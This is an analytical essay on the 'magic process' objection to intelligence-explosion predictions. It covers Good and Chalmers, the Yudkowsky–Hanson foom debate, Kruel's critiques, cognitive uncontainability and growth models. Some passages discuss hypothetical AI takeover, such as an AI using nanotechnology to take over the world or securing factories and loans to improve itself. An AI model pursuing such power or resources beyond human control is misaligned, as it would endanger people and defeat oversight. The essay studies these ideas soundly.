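# The "magic process" objection to the intelligence explosion: could a higher level of intelligence bring miraculous speed-ups?

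## The intelligence explosion argument and the charge that it needs magic

An intelligence explosion is a period of rapid progress in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement, whether a system edits itself or designs a successor. People who expect such an explosion disagree about its speed. Some expect AI research to become a few times faster, while others expect decades of new technology within weeks.

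Critics reply that the faster predictions come true only if a "magic process" begins at some higher level of intelligence and yields gains that no known way of improving AI would explain. The phrase has no known author and is best treated as a label for a family of objections.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

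Good's passage describes one machine that can design better ones. The explosion comes from repeating that step, though Good left the repetition implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes it explicit by describing a series of systems in which each creates a successor that is better at AI research. Good's definition doesn't guarantee that the later improvements will be as large as the early ones.

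In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out this reasoning as a series of premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one is false. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows.

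1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualifier "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a simple lack of interest. Chalmers defined the timescales loosely. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, but allowed that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps.

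Chalmers supported premise 1 by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight and, on the most plausible account, "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Premise 2 rests on the idea that the method that first produces AI can probably be improved, as nearly every computer program can. Premise 3 contains the explosion itself, and Chalmers argued for it by induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system and AI₀ its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If each system in the series can create another that exceeds its intelligence by at least δ, then enough repetitions will reach AI++.

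That induction depends on one substantive assumption, that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can build something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could have built. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis. The charge of magic is naturally directed at this step, where the argument assumes that every generation can build a *sufficiently* better one.

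Whether machines reach AI++ depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Suppose that AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence, on some agreed scale. If every generation improves on its creator by 10%, 49 generations are enough. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still builds a better one, without end, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

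Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this structural kind, but still found the proportionality thesis plausible. As his main evidence, he suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human is small on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing important. This is some reason to think that modest differences in ability can have large effects on what gets built. It is weaker evidence for the thesis itself, which concerns whether the thing built will design a successor that improves on it by as much again, and Turing's computer did not design its successor.

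Chalmers acknowledged that an argument for an intelligence explosion that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as its logarithm, so the measure has to match ordinary judgements of what counts as much more intelligent. He also offered a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires only a capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and other abilities that people care about. The link is an extra assumption, because programming ability could in principle explode while the ability to cure diseases or settle wars improved only a little.

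### Faster thinking and better thinking

The induction sets no timescale. To get from "eventually" to "soon after", Chalmers added a separate assumption that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. An older argument describes an explosion in speed alone.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff set out that argument in 1985, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of design work, and that AI systems equal to human engineers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so speed would pass every finite level within four years. As Chalmers noted, the laws of physics rule this out, but speed may still be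 able to increase a great deal before it reaches the physical limit.

The designers in this story think faster than human engineers, but they never have a thought that a human engineer could not have had. In an intelligence explosion the thinking also gets better, so later systems grasp or solve things that earlier ones could not in any reasonable amount of time. Chalmers described the two explosions as logically independent, though they would reinforce each other if they happened together.

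In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter examined how far greater speed amounts to greater intelligence. He imagined a society of minds living inside a computer simulation. If the computer speeds up, the minds and their surroundings speed up together, and the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. From the inside, this speed explosion has made nobody more intelligent. If only the minds speed up, they have more time to reflect on each observation, which should improve their decisions. But they also receive less new information for each hour of thought, and Hutter suspected that there is a limit to what a mind can do with a fixed amount of information, however long it thinks. Humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, which also suggests that speed and intelligence are different.

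Some of what looks like better thinking is just more thinking, so the boundary between the two is not perfectly sharp. Hutter pointed out that many AI programs give better answers when they have more computing power. A chess program, for example, plays better when it searches further ahead, even though its method is the same.

Still, the distinction matters for the charge of magic. Faster chips and more copies of a program are familiar ways to get more work done, so a prediction that relies only on them needs no mysterious process. Its weakness is bottlenecks, the parts of the work that do not get faster. A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster still waits a week for a week-long experiment. If a prediction relies instead on better thinking, its defenders have to give some reason to believe that such thinking is possible and would have the effects they expect.

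### Three versions of the claim

In the modest version, AI research runs several times faster because AI systems do much of the work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases where the loop merely improves the speed of progress "by some multiple" or where the gains soon fizzle out. Its early examples are ordinary ones, such as AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks or wrote code for new AI systems. A fixed multiple is hardly an explosion in Good's sense, because progress doesn't keep accelerating. If research becomes three times faster and stays at that pace, each year brings three years of progress at the old rate.

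Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) worded the strong version precisely in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some respondents to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to judge an argument. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technology, including AI itself. In less than five years, this loop could cause "technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times faster). This claim covers technology as a whole, so it is much stronger than a claim of a tenfold speed-up in AI research alone.

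The survey took place in the autumn of 2023, and 299 people answered this question. The median answer was that the argument had a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. On a related question, about a dramatic increase in the rate of global technological progress, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that it would come within two years of machines reaching that level and an 80% chance that it would come within thirty. So AI researchers at the time mostly took the acceleration seriously but doubted that it would be immediate. Their answers should be treated as little more than a record of opinion. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and Grace and colleagues warned that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting, and that small changes in the wording of other questions had moved the answers by decades.

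Some predictions fall between the strong and the extreme versions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, envisages AI that can do the work of human researchers and so compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

The extreme version is Yudkowsky's "foom", a sudden jump in capability. Yudkowsky defended it in a 2008 online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who mainly doubted that a single system could get so far ahead of the rest of the world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of a "fast" increase in capability as one on "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting system would quickly make advances that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology, which builds materials and machines from individual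 molecules. Making twenty years of advances in two weeks would be a speed-up of more than 500 times.

Yudkowsky accepted that self-improvement can stall. In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), he gave the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it gains perhaps 50% in speed, once, and then never improves again. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, did somewhat better before it too stalled. Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently capable AI would keep improving, because each improvement would be large enough to make others possible. He also thought that a pace between stalling and explosion, slow enough for humans to follow, would require an unlikely coincidence.

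Compute also played a small part in this picture. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the classic scenario as a "brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team, which goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. Yudkowsky suspected, as "a very rough eyeball estimate", that a mind roughly comparable to a human one could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe one from 1996. The later assessment counts this emphasis on algorithms against him, on the ground that AI progress after 2012 depended heavily on growing compute. That track record does not refute foom, which concerns what a much more capable system would do, but it makes it more important to ask where the gains would come from. The less hardware a scenario allows for, the more of the speed-up has to come from better methods of thinking, and nobody yet knows what those are.

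### The objection as an argument

The charge of magic can now take a definite form.

1. The predicted gains exceed what known methods deliver.
2. So an unknown process must supply them.
3. Nobody has given grounds to believe in that process.

If all this is right, there is no good reason to expect the predicted gains. The conclusion is limited in one respect: it would leave the explosion unsupported without showing it to be impossible. In Chalmers's terms the objection is a challenge to the proportionality thesis. It leaves alone the question of whether humans can build AI in the first place, and also the possibility that somebody will choose to stop. (Yudkowsky used the word "magic" in the 2008 debate as well, for a purpose of his own.)

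Step 2 follows from premise 1, at least for anyone who expects the gains to occur. The dispute is therefore about premises 1 and 3, which the following sections test.

Premise 1 looks weak against the modest version of the claim, since ordinary automation can make research faster, though how much faster has to be measured. It looks much stronger against foom, because no familiar method of improving research speeds it up by a factor of 500. It is harder to judge how much force it has against the strong version. Gains multiply, so ten successive improvements of 26% each give a factor of ten, even if no single known method makes technology ten times faster. A critic therefore has to show that the known methods fall short even when they build on one another.

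As for premise 3, a person can have grounds to believe in a process without being able to describe it. Chalmers's appeal to evolution relies on this kind of inference. Human intelligence exists, so we know that some physical process produces it, even if we don't know how the brain works. But the inference starts from an observed result, and nobody has observed the results that the extreme version predicts, so its defenders need another kind of evidence.

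## What "magic" means in this debate

Critics and defenders of the intelligence explosion both use the word "magic", and they use it for at least four different things:

- an empty explanation, in which "intelligence" names the result somebody expects and leaves out the means;
- an unforeseen method, which works by ordinary natural laws but which a less capable mind could not have predicted;
- a threshold power, which is absent below some level of intelligence and appears abruptly above it;
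- a forbidden gain, which physics or mathematics rules out.

Of these meanings of "magic," only a forbidden gain is impossible. Unforeseen methods and threshold powers may be real. An empty explanation is a flaw in an argument for a speed-up, but it doesn't settle whether the speed-up is possible. The charge of magic can sound stronger than it is when a critic defends one of these meanings and the audience hears another.

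### Intelligence as an empty explanation

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, Alexander Kruel, who posted on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, accused believers in the intelligence explosion of explaining nothing. Yudkowsky had complained in a 2007 essay that people use "emergence" as a mysterious explanation instead of a real one, as *Emergence Spirals* (2025) recounts. Kruel rewrote that essay with "intelligence" in place of "emergence", turning it against predictions like Yudkowsky's own.

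Kruel's test has two parts. The first is to delete the word "intelligence". The prediction that an AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology becomes the prediction that it will do so by inventing nanotechnology, which is no less informative. The second part is to replace "intelligence" with "magic". An AI that uses superior intelligence to gain vastly superhuman abilities within weeks becomes one that uses magic to do so. If the new sentence is as informative as the old one, "intelligence" explained nothing. Kruel's underlying complaint was that the hypothesis has "no moving parts", meaning no detailed model that somebody could work through to learn what the AI will do. The statement that a machine sorts a list with quicksort, a standard sorting procedure, passes the test because anyone can inspect the procedure.

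The modest version of the intelligence explosion also passes the test. Someone can predict that AI research will run three times faster because AI systems write the code and launch experiments overnight, and this explains the speed-up without the word "intelligence". Someone who predicts that a system will make twenty years of advances in two weeks because it is so much more intelligent fails the test. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is a harder case. With "magic" in place of "intelligence", it is still a definite claim about how a machine's ability depends on its designer's, and it could be false, but the wording gives no reason to think it true.

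A commenter called Yvain replied that ordinary words of this kind do explain things. "The cheetah will win the race because it is fast" rules out a head start and lazy competitors, and "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out superior numbers, better technology and luck. Neither statement explains the result at the lowest level, that of muscles or brain cells, but people rarely need such an explanation.

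Another commenter thought the comparison too generous. An observer can count soldiers and measure rates of fire before a battle, but usually infers a general's "tactical ability" from the victories it is supposed to explain. One in sixteen generals who are no more skilled than their opponents would win four evenly matched battles in a row by luck. Yvain answered that four such wins still leave a 93% chance of real skill, if skill and luck were equally likely explanations to begin with. But if only one general in a hundred has the skill to be sure of winning, four wins raise the probability of skill to only about 14%.

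The same commenter also suggested a legitimate meaning for the word. Being smarter may be "a summary for having nailed down many details in a functional whole" rather than a basic property like mass, and anyone who tries to build something smarter finds only the details. Anyone who predicts higher intelligence in an intelligence explosion should therefore explain which details would improve, such as memory, speed of learning or the choice of experiments.

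Even so, a word can refer to something real before anyone can explain it. One participant compared "intelligence" to "iron ore" in pre-modern times, when people could describe the ore only as a rock that looked a certain way and yielded iron after a certain process. They could produce iron without knowing the chemistry.

The deletion test also has a flaw. Kruel's example already mentions nanotechnology, so the AI doesn't have to work out what to use. Another commenter tried the test on an AI that uses its intelligence to take over the world by doing something unforeseeable. Deleting the intelligence leaves an AI that just does something unforeseeable. Most unforeseeable acts wouldn't let it take over the world, so it needs some ability to find the few that would, and we need a word for that ability.

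Kruel's test therefore challenges a style of argument. A later reply to Yvain narrowed the post's point to the claim that nobody can estimate the probability or size of an AI's advantage from a term as vague as "intelligence". None of these objections refutes that claim, but it does not show that the advantage would be small. The charge of "magic" also does not apply to a defender who names the means by which an AI would gain its advantage.

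### The searchlight and "But what, magic?"

Kruel offered something closer to a mechanism in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a post from about 2011. The post compares intelligence to a searchlight for "unknown unknowns", discoveries nobody yet knows to look for. A more intelligent system has a brighter light, but the discoveries may lie further and further apart, so an explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than the distances between them.

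Suppose each discovery lets the light reach 10% further, but each gap is 20% wider than the last. However bright the light is at first, it will eventually fail to reach the next discovery. If the light instead reaches 20% further each time and the gaps widen by 10%, each search is easier than the last. This image is better than simply appealing to diminishing returns because it separates how good the searcher is from how hard the search has become.

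Kruel saw no reason to assume that gains in intelligence would outpace the widening gaps between discoveries, but gave no measurement to show that they wouldn't. Commenters offered rough evidence on both sides. One observed that some major universities have more scientists today than at any time in the nineteenth century, yet ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations don't appear constantly. Another replied that more innovation happens where there are more scientists with more time to think, and that AI could greatly increase both. These observations are compatible, because discoveries can become harder to find while the number of searchers grows fast enough to compensate.

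Kruel's retort about magic comes later in the post, in a passage about resources. He argued that an AI without advanced nanotechnology would depend on the existing economy. It might have to buy shares in chip manufacturers or talk people into building factories, and those people would ask questions. The AI would need more resources to become more intelligent, but would need to be more intelligent to get those resources quickly. He expected supporters of Yudkowsky's institute to answer that the AI might use something nobody had thought of, and asked, "But what, magic?"

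This is a fair request for evidence, because a defender who has run out of known methods can't restore the argument merely by saying that there may be others. But it doesn't refute the argument, because methods that nobody has thought of do exist. One commenter also suggested an ordinary way out of the circle. An AI with a convincing business plan could borrow the resources first and repay the loan after it had improved.

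### Methods that a lesser mind could not foresee

Yudkowsky had already adopted the word for such methods. In posts that he and Hanson later published together, he listed five reasons to expect sudden jumps from a self-improving mind: cascades, in which one development leads to another; cycles, in which a system reinvests its gains; insight, which makes a hard problem easy; recursion, the self-improvement loop; and magic.

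Yudkowsky used "magic" to mean advances that people cannot foresee, not anything supernatural. Victorians predicting the future would have described flying machines and gigantic engines. A few visionaries might have suggested space travel or computers like Charles Babbage's, but they would hardly have thought of nanotechnology. Later generations went beyond what the Victorians could foresee without having better brains. The gap between a wolf and a human with a gun is wider because their brains also differ. Yudkowsky concluded that a mind smarter than his own, trying to improve itself, would probably find bigger advances than he could imagine.

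Yudkowsky (2015) later made this idea more exact in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calling an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when an observer can't hold all its possible strategies in mind. A chess novice can't predict a strong program's moves, but knows the rules, knows the program won't knock over the board, and will recognise checkmate.

*Strong uncontainability* defines the "strong" form as one in which the agent can use parts of the world that the observer has no way to model, so the observer would not expect the plan to work even after seeing it in full. The standard example is an air conditioner. In a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2017), Yudkowsky imagined showing the design to somebody in 1517. That person couldn't tell that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends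 on its pressure. Yudkowsky used "magic" as a metaphor for this gap.

The air conditioner example shows that whether something is magic in this sense depends on what the observer knows. The machine was routine to an engineer in 2017. So a critic can be right that a predicted gain requires an unknown process, even if that process turns out to be ordinary engineering to anyone who knows the relevant facts.

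Defenders of the idea acknowledge that it has limits. In a small enough domain, no mind can surprise a competent opponent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a fuller copy of the 2015 entry, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can only draw against somebody who knows the basic strategies. Surprising behavior is also poor evidence of superior ability, because an AI may do unexpected things by looking where humans rarely look, while being less competent than humans overall.

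Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the existence of unknown options should raise the returns an observer expects a rational agent to get, because the agent can pursue the good options and leave the bad ones alone. Suppose an undiscovered method is equally likely to bring an agent a gain of ten units or a loss of ten. An agent that has to adopt the method blindly gains nothing on average, but one that can find out first and decline a bad method gains an average of five.

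The example also shows that the agent must be able to tell good options from bad ones with a reasonable amount of time and resources. For a new AI training method, that may take a long experiment. Kruel had asked a similar question about how a superhuman intelligence would know what it could come up with. Even if the agent can tell, the argument implies only that the expected gain goes up, whether by 1% or a thousandfold.

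Yudkowsky also recognised the danger that a believer can answer any limit a sceptic proposes by saying that a smarter mind might find a way around it. He called an argument that nobody can defeat under any circumstances insensitive to reality, and admitted that he didn't know how people should argue about returns from unforeseen methods so that they would notice if there were none. But he insisted that his case for foom was meant to succeed without those returns. If it does, a critic who rules out unforeseen methods removes a reason to expect even faster progress, but still has to deal with the other four sources of sudden jumps.

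### Do past surprises justify expecting a particular one?

History supports a general expectation of surprise quite well. For example, Kruel asked in his post why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from the rules alone, and a commenter later replied that one now had. In Go, as MIRI pointed out, AlphaGo Zero needed three days of play against itself to reach a level far above the best humans. Its design was simpler than that of its predecessor, which had started from human games.

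Some future method will almost certainly astonish present-day researchers, but it is much harder to justify predicting a particular surprise, such as a method that makes AI research 500 times faster within weeks. People have a poor record of predicting which apparent impossibilities will come true, so the fact that some did supports a crank's forecast as much as a sound forecaster's. Surprises can also be unwelcome. Nineteenth-century scientists did not know that nothing can travel faster than light, and when physicists learned it, the range of machines they thought possible shrank.

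The advances in the famous examples also took a long time. Five centuries separate the person of 1517 from the air conditioner of 2017. Making that much progress in two weeks would require progress to be about 13,000 times faster. The example shows that unforeseen methods exist, but it provides no evidence that anyone, or anything, can find five centuries' worth of them that quickly.

Asking how well people understand a domain is a better approach than bare induction. The entry on *strong uncontainability* distinguishes domains this way. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and people keep discovering surprising ways to exploit it, so a more capable mind would probably find others. Chemistry is different because its rules are known precisely and follow from an underlying theory.

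Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of domain. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses paperclip manufacturing to argue that a superintelligent adviser would offer no "unrecognizable magic". The adviser would recommend good equipment, cheap metals and sensible factory locations, much as a consultant would, but with better judgement. That is plausible for paperclips, which people have understood for a long time. The design of minds is less well understood. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that nobody had a strong grasp of the range of possible thinking methods. This leaves room for large surprises in AI design, but it also means that nobody, including Yudkowsky, has a basis for saying how large they will be.

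Robin Hanson objected to the whole style of reasoning. In a post of 3 December 2008, he wrote that new theories and abstractions are far too easy to invent, and that people should test them "near", where they have plenty of data, before applying them "far", where they have little. For instance, if somebody proposes a new kind of matter to fill the distant voids in the universe, people should ask whether anyone can find or make some nearby. A week earlier, Hanson had cited psychological research on how people think about distant events. In one study, students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to take place further in the future.

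Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. The next day, Yudkowsky replied at greater length that familiar data don't settle which abstraction to use. For example, Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, fits equally well with explanations based on the passage of time, rising investment, or the amount of thinking researchers do. These explanations give different forecasts once the researchers themselves run on faster chips.

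This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a well-tested trend can simply be extended. It is a weaker defence of magic, because Moore's law at least gives rival theories some numbers to fit, whereas "there will be methods that I can't imagine" fits every possible history of technology. Hanson's demand is also easier to meet than it may seem, since a defender could look at how often an unexpected method has made a whole field several times more productive, and how long the change took. This would give some idea of the usual size and speed of such jumps, though it would not reveal the next method.

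### How easily people see magic

People may dismiss predictions about AI because they call things magical too readily. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (Expertium, 2025) responds to someone who had said that intelligence is not magic, so a superintelligent AI couldn't do anything too weird. It agrees that no mind can override the laws of physics, but argues that ordinary humans already do things that most people would have thought impossible.

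The essay gives five examples. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, identified Indonesia from a picture of nothing but blue sky. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison. The artist Stephen Wiltshire flew over New York for twenty minutes and then made a nineteen-foot drawing of it, with the right number of windows. Magnus Carlsen played chess blindfolded against ten people. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender by phone.

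Commenters took most of these apart:

- The Rainbolt video is a selection of the best guesses, and Rainbolt attributes the skill largely to practice.
- Blindfold chess uses the ability to picture future positions that every good player needs anyway.
- Guzmán had suitcases of cash with which to bribe the guards, and a brother outside who ran the business.
- Surrounded robbers often have good reason to surrender.

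Several people also doubted that the examples had much to do with intelligence, because the skills involved seemed narrow, and a camera or a chess engine could partly replace them.

One commenter defended the essay by imagining a single AI that has all of these abilities and can run many copies of itself. Another replied that this assumes most of the conclusion, since the essay gives no reason to expect one system to acquire them all.

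The feats still suggest that intuition is a poor guide to what is possible, since people are so easily astonished by other people. A critic therefore needs a better argument than "that sounds like magic". But commenters who looked closely at the feats found that they depended on practice, money or favourable circumstances, any of which can take a long time to obtain. None of the five feats made research faster either, so they are not evidence for the feedback loop on which an intelligence explosion depends.

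### A power that appears past a threshold

Kruel also asked what evidence there is for a principle that, once discovered, would allow superhuman intelligence to grow overnight. Such a principle would be a threshold power. It could surprise people even if they understood the method, because the result would arrive suddenly.

A result can be sudden without having a mysterious cause. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from uranium and graphite. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to less than one successor, and keeps growing if it leads to more than one. Fermi had calculated that the average would pass one between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium.

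The team controlled the finished pile with a rod that absorbed neutrons, and pulled it out a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and levelled off. Fermi then ordered one more pull of twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Each neutron had on average only 1.0006 successors, and the radiation grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the average had been 1.0006 counting only the undelayed neutrons, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

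Someone who knew only the earlier readings would have expected the radiation to level off again, so a smooth record doesn't prove that the future will be smooth. But Fermi got the right answer because he knew which quantity mattered and where the threshold lay, not because he allowed for unknown possibilities. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not intend to argue by analogy, and that nobody understands thinking methods well enough to make a comparable calculation.

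He did propose a candidate for the threshold, the point at which an AI can do AI research as human researchers do it. Below that point, the AI may be like a mouse trying to redesign mice, with results no better than chance. His median guess was that an explosion would need much more than an improved optimising compiler but significantly less than what he called a "fast parallel von Neumann", a machine that matches the mathematician John von Neumann and explores computer science faster and more widely than human researchers ever have. This proposal is not an empty explanation, because it identifies an ability that people can test for. It leaves open how much each improvement would contribute to the next after an AI has crossed the threshold.

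Yudkowsky also tried to roughly estimate the odds of such a crossing. AI developers keep building systems that search more possibilities than any earlier system of equal intelligence, or that are more intelligent than any earlier system that searched as many. None had set off an explosion by 2013. He used Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from its past frequency when nothing else is known. If an event has not happened in n trials, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next one. He concluded that the next such system probably would not start an explosion, but that the chance of some system doing so in the coming decades was much higher.

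Suppose there have been 60 such systems. The rule then gives the next one a 1 in 62 chance, or about 1.6%, of setting off an explosion. The chance that at least one of the next 60 does so is about 50%. This is not a serious warning, because the calculation uses no information about AI. It gives the same 50% for anything that has failed to happen in 60 attempts, including things that can never happen. The rule describes how an ignorant observer might bet, and knowledge about how AI systems improve should quickly replace it.

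A critic can therefore fairly ask anyone who predicts a threshold power which quantity crosses the threshold and why the threshold lies where it does. Without answers, the prediction has little support. But if it comes with answers, "progress has been gradual so far" is a weak reply, as the readings in Chicago show.

### A gain that physics or mathematics forbids

The most severe form of the charge is that the predicted gain can't happen at all. But people often state the supposed limit too broadly, treating a limit on one method as a limit on every method. Turning lead into gold was a standard example of the impossible, and Yudkowsky listed it among the feats that later science accomplished. No mind, however intelligent, can do it with ordinary chemical reagents, as the alchemists tried to, because chemical reactions leave the nuclei of atoms unchanged. Nuclear reactions can do it because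 they change the nuclei.

Some believers in superintelligence doubt that humans can recognise such limits. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) presents their argument with the story of a chimpanzee that feels safe in a tree because it can't imagine ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. On this view, everything looks physically impossible to a dim enough mind.

The chimpanzee had no theory of what can reach a treetop and failed to think of a way. Physicists would have to make a different kind of mistake, because a physicist who says that no machine can run without energy relies on a law that people have tested in a vast range of circumstances. That law could still be wrong somewhere, and Yudkowsky thought it reasonable to suspect that future abilities will exceed some limit of present-day physics. He added that this does not make an error in any particular law probable.

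There is also independent evidence that some forbidden gains are impossible. If faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why no alien civilisation has reached the Earth. If people could ever travel back to the present, there should be time travellers here now. These are reasons to think that even a superintelligence will find no loophole, and they don't depend on anyone's ability to imagine one. Mathematical limits are firmer still, though usually narrower. Checkers ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly, so a person who followed a complete table of perfect moves could hold any superintelligence to a draw.

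The charge is partly justified against careless writing about abundance. *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the newsletter *The Seneca Effect*, accuses the AI entrepreneur Emad Mostaque of assuming that intelligence removes material limits on energy, copper, lithium and cooling water. A better design can use less copper per machine, but the copper it does use still has to be mined.

Advocates of foom know the objection. The *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, list "Even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics" among the book's topics. Yudkowsky had answered briefly in 2008, accepting that there are ultimate limits on what finite hardware can do and on how much hardware anyone can assemble in a given time. He argued that these limits don't affect the prediction if they are very high compared with human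 brains.

This is a correct answer to the bare appeal to physics. A physical limit far above human intelligence would still leave room for a large improvement. To show that foom is impossible, a critic has to find a limit that takes effect close to the human level, or one that restricts the pace of improvement as well as its final extent. The theory of computation may contain such limits, since some problems take impractically long to solve in the worst case with any known method. Solomonoff's endless doublings would require a gain that physics forbids. Twenty years of advances in two weeks is an extraordinary prediction, but nobody has named a law of physics that it would break.

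## How large the gains must be for progress to run away

Whether a feedback loop leads to an explosion depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky's example of an optimising compiler illustrates this with simple arithmetic.

### A compiler that improves itself

An optimising compiler that runs on its own code speeds itself up only once, because the faster version makes the same changes to programs as the old one. Yudkowsky then imagined a compiler that searches for optimisations until its time runs out, so a faster version finds more of them. Suppose the first run makes it 20% faster. The new version gets 20% more done in the same time, which makes the next version 24% faster than the original. The one after that is 24.8% faster, and the total gain levels off at 25%, because each gain adds a further gain only one-fifth its size (20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 +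 … = 25).

If each gain is m times the previous one, the gains total 20/(1 − m) per cent for m below 1. With m = 0.9 the compiler ends up three times as fast as the original, and with m = 0.99 it is 21 times as fast. At m = 1 every run adds another 20 percentage points, so the total has no limit. Above 1, each gain is larger than the last. Fermi's reactor had the same threshold, since each neutron had to lead to more than one successor. A loop just below the threshold can still make a system many times better before it stalls.

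The gains must also be reinvested repeatedly. In his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compared an ordinary compiler to someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year. That person's income rises to $100,500 a year and then stops growing. If an investor holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the holding grows by a compounding 4% a year.

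Yudkowsky's test for a strong feedback loop is to increase the output from outside and see how much the rate of improvement changes. He guessed that if chip engineers had computers from ten years in the future, the next doubling of computing power would take perhaps 17 months instead of 18, because computers do only a small part of the work. One commenter disagreed, arguing that engineers could not simulate modern chips on old machines. Yudkowsky replied that they could link many old machines together. Neither had measurements. The effect would be far larger if the engineers were programs running on the chips, since chips six doublings ahead would make them work 2⁶ = 64 times faster.

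Hanson objected that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating, and that Yudkowsky's model left out items that even the simplest standard growth models include. The first point is correct, as the compiler example shows. Economists have since added the missing items.

### The growth equation

Many recent models of an intelligence explosion reduce to one equation, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes as its starting point:

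dA/dt = kA^r

A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k sets the initial pace, and r is the returns parameter. Doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r. If r is 1, the rate doubles, just as doubling a bank balance doubles the interest it earns at a fixed rate. The rate less than doubles if r is below 1 and more than doubles if r is above 1.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^r and integrate. If A starts at 1, the result for any r other than 1 is

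A(t) = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

and for r = 1 it is the exponential e^(kt). With k = 1 per year, r = 0.5 gives A = (1 + t/2)², and r = 1.5 gives A = 1/(1 − t/2)². The three cases look similar at first and then separate:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 years | 3.98 | 7.3 | 40,000 |

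With r = 1.5, A passes every finite level before the end of the second year. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and on a graph the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. Hardly anyone who uses these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation must stop describing the world by the date of the asymptote, though it may describe much of the rise before then.

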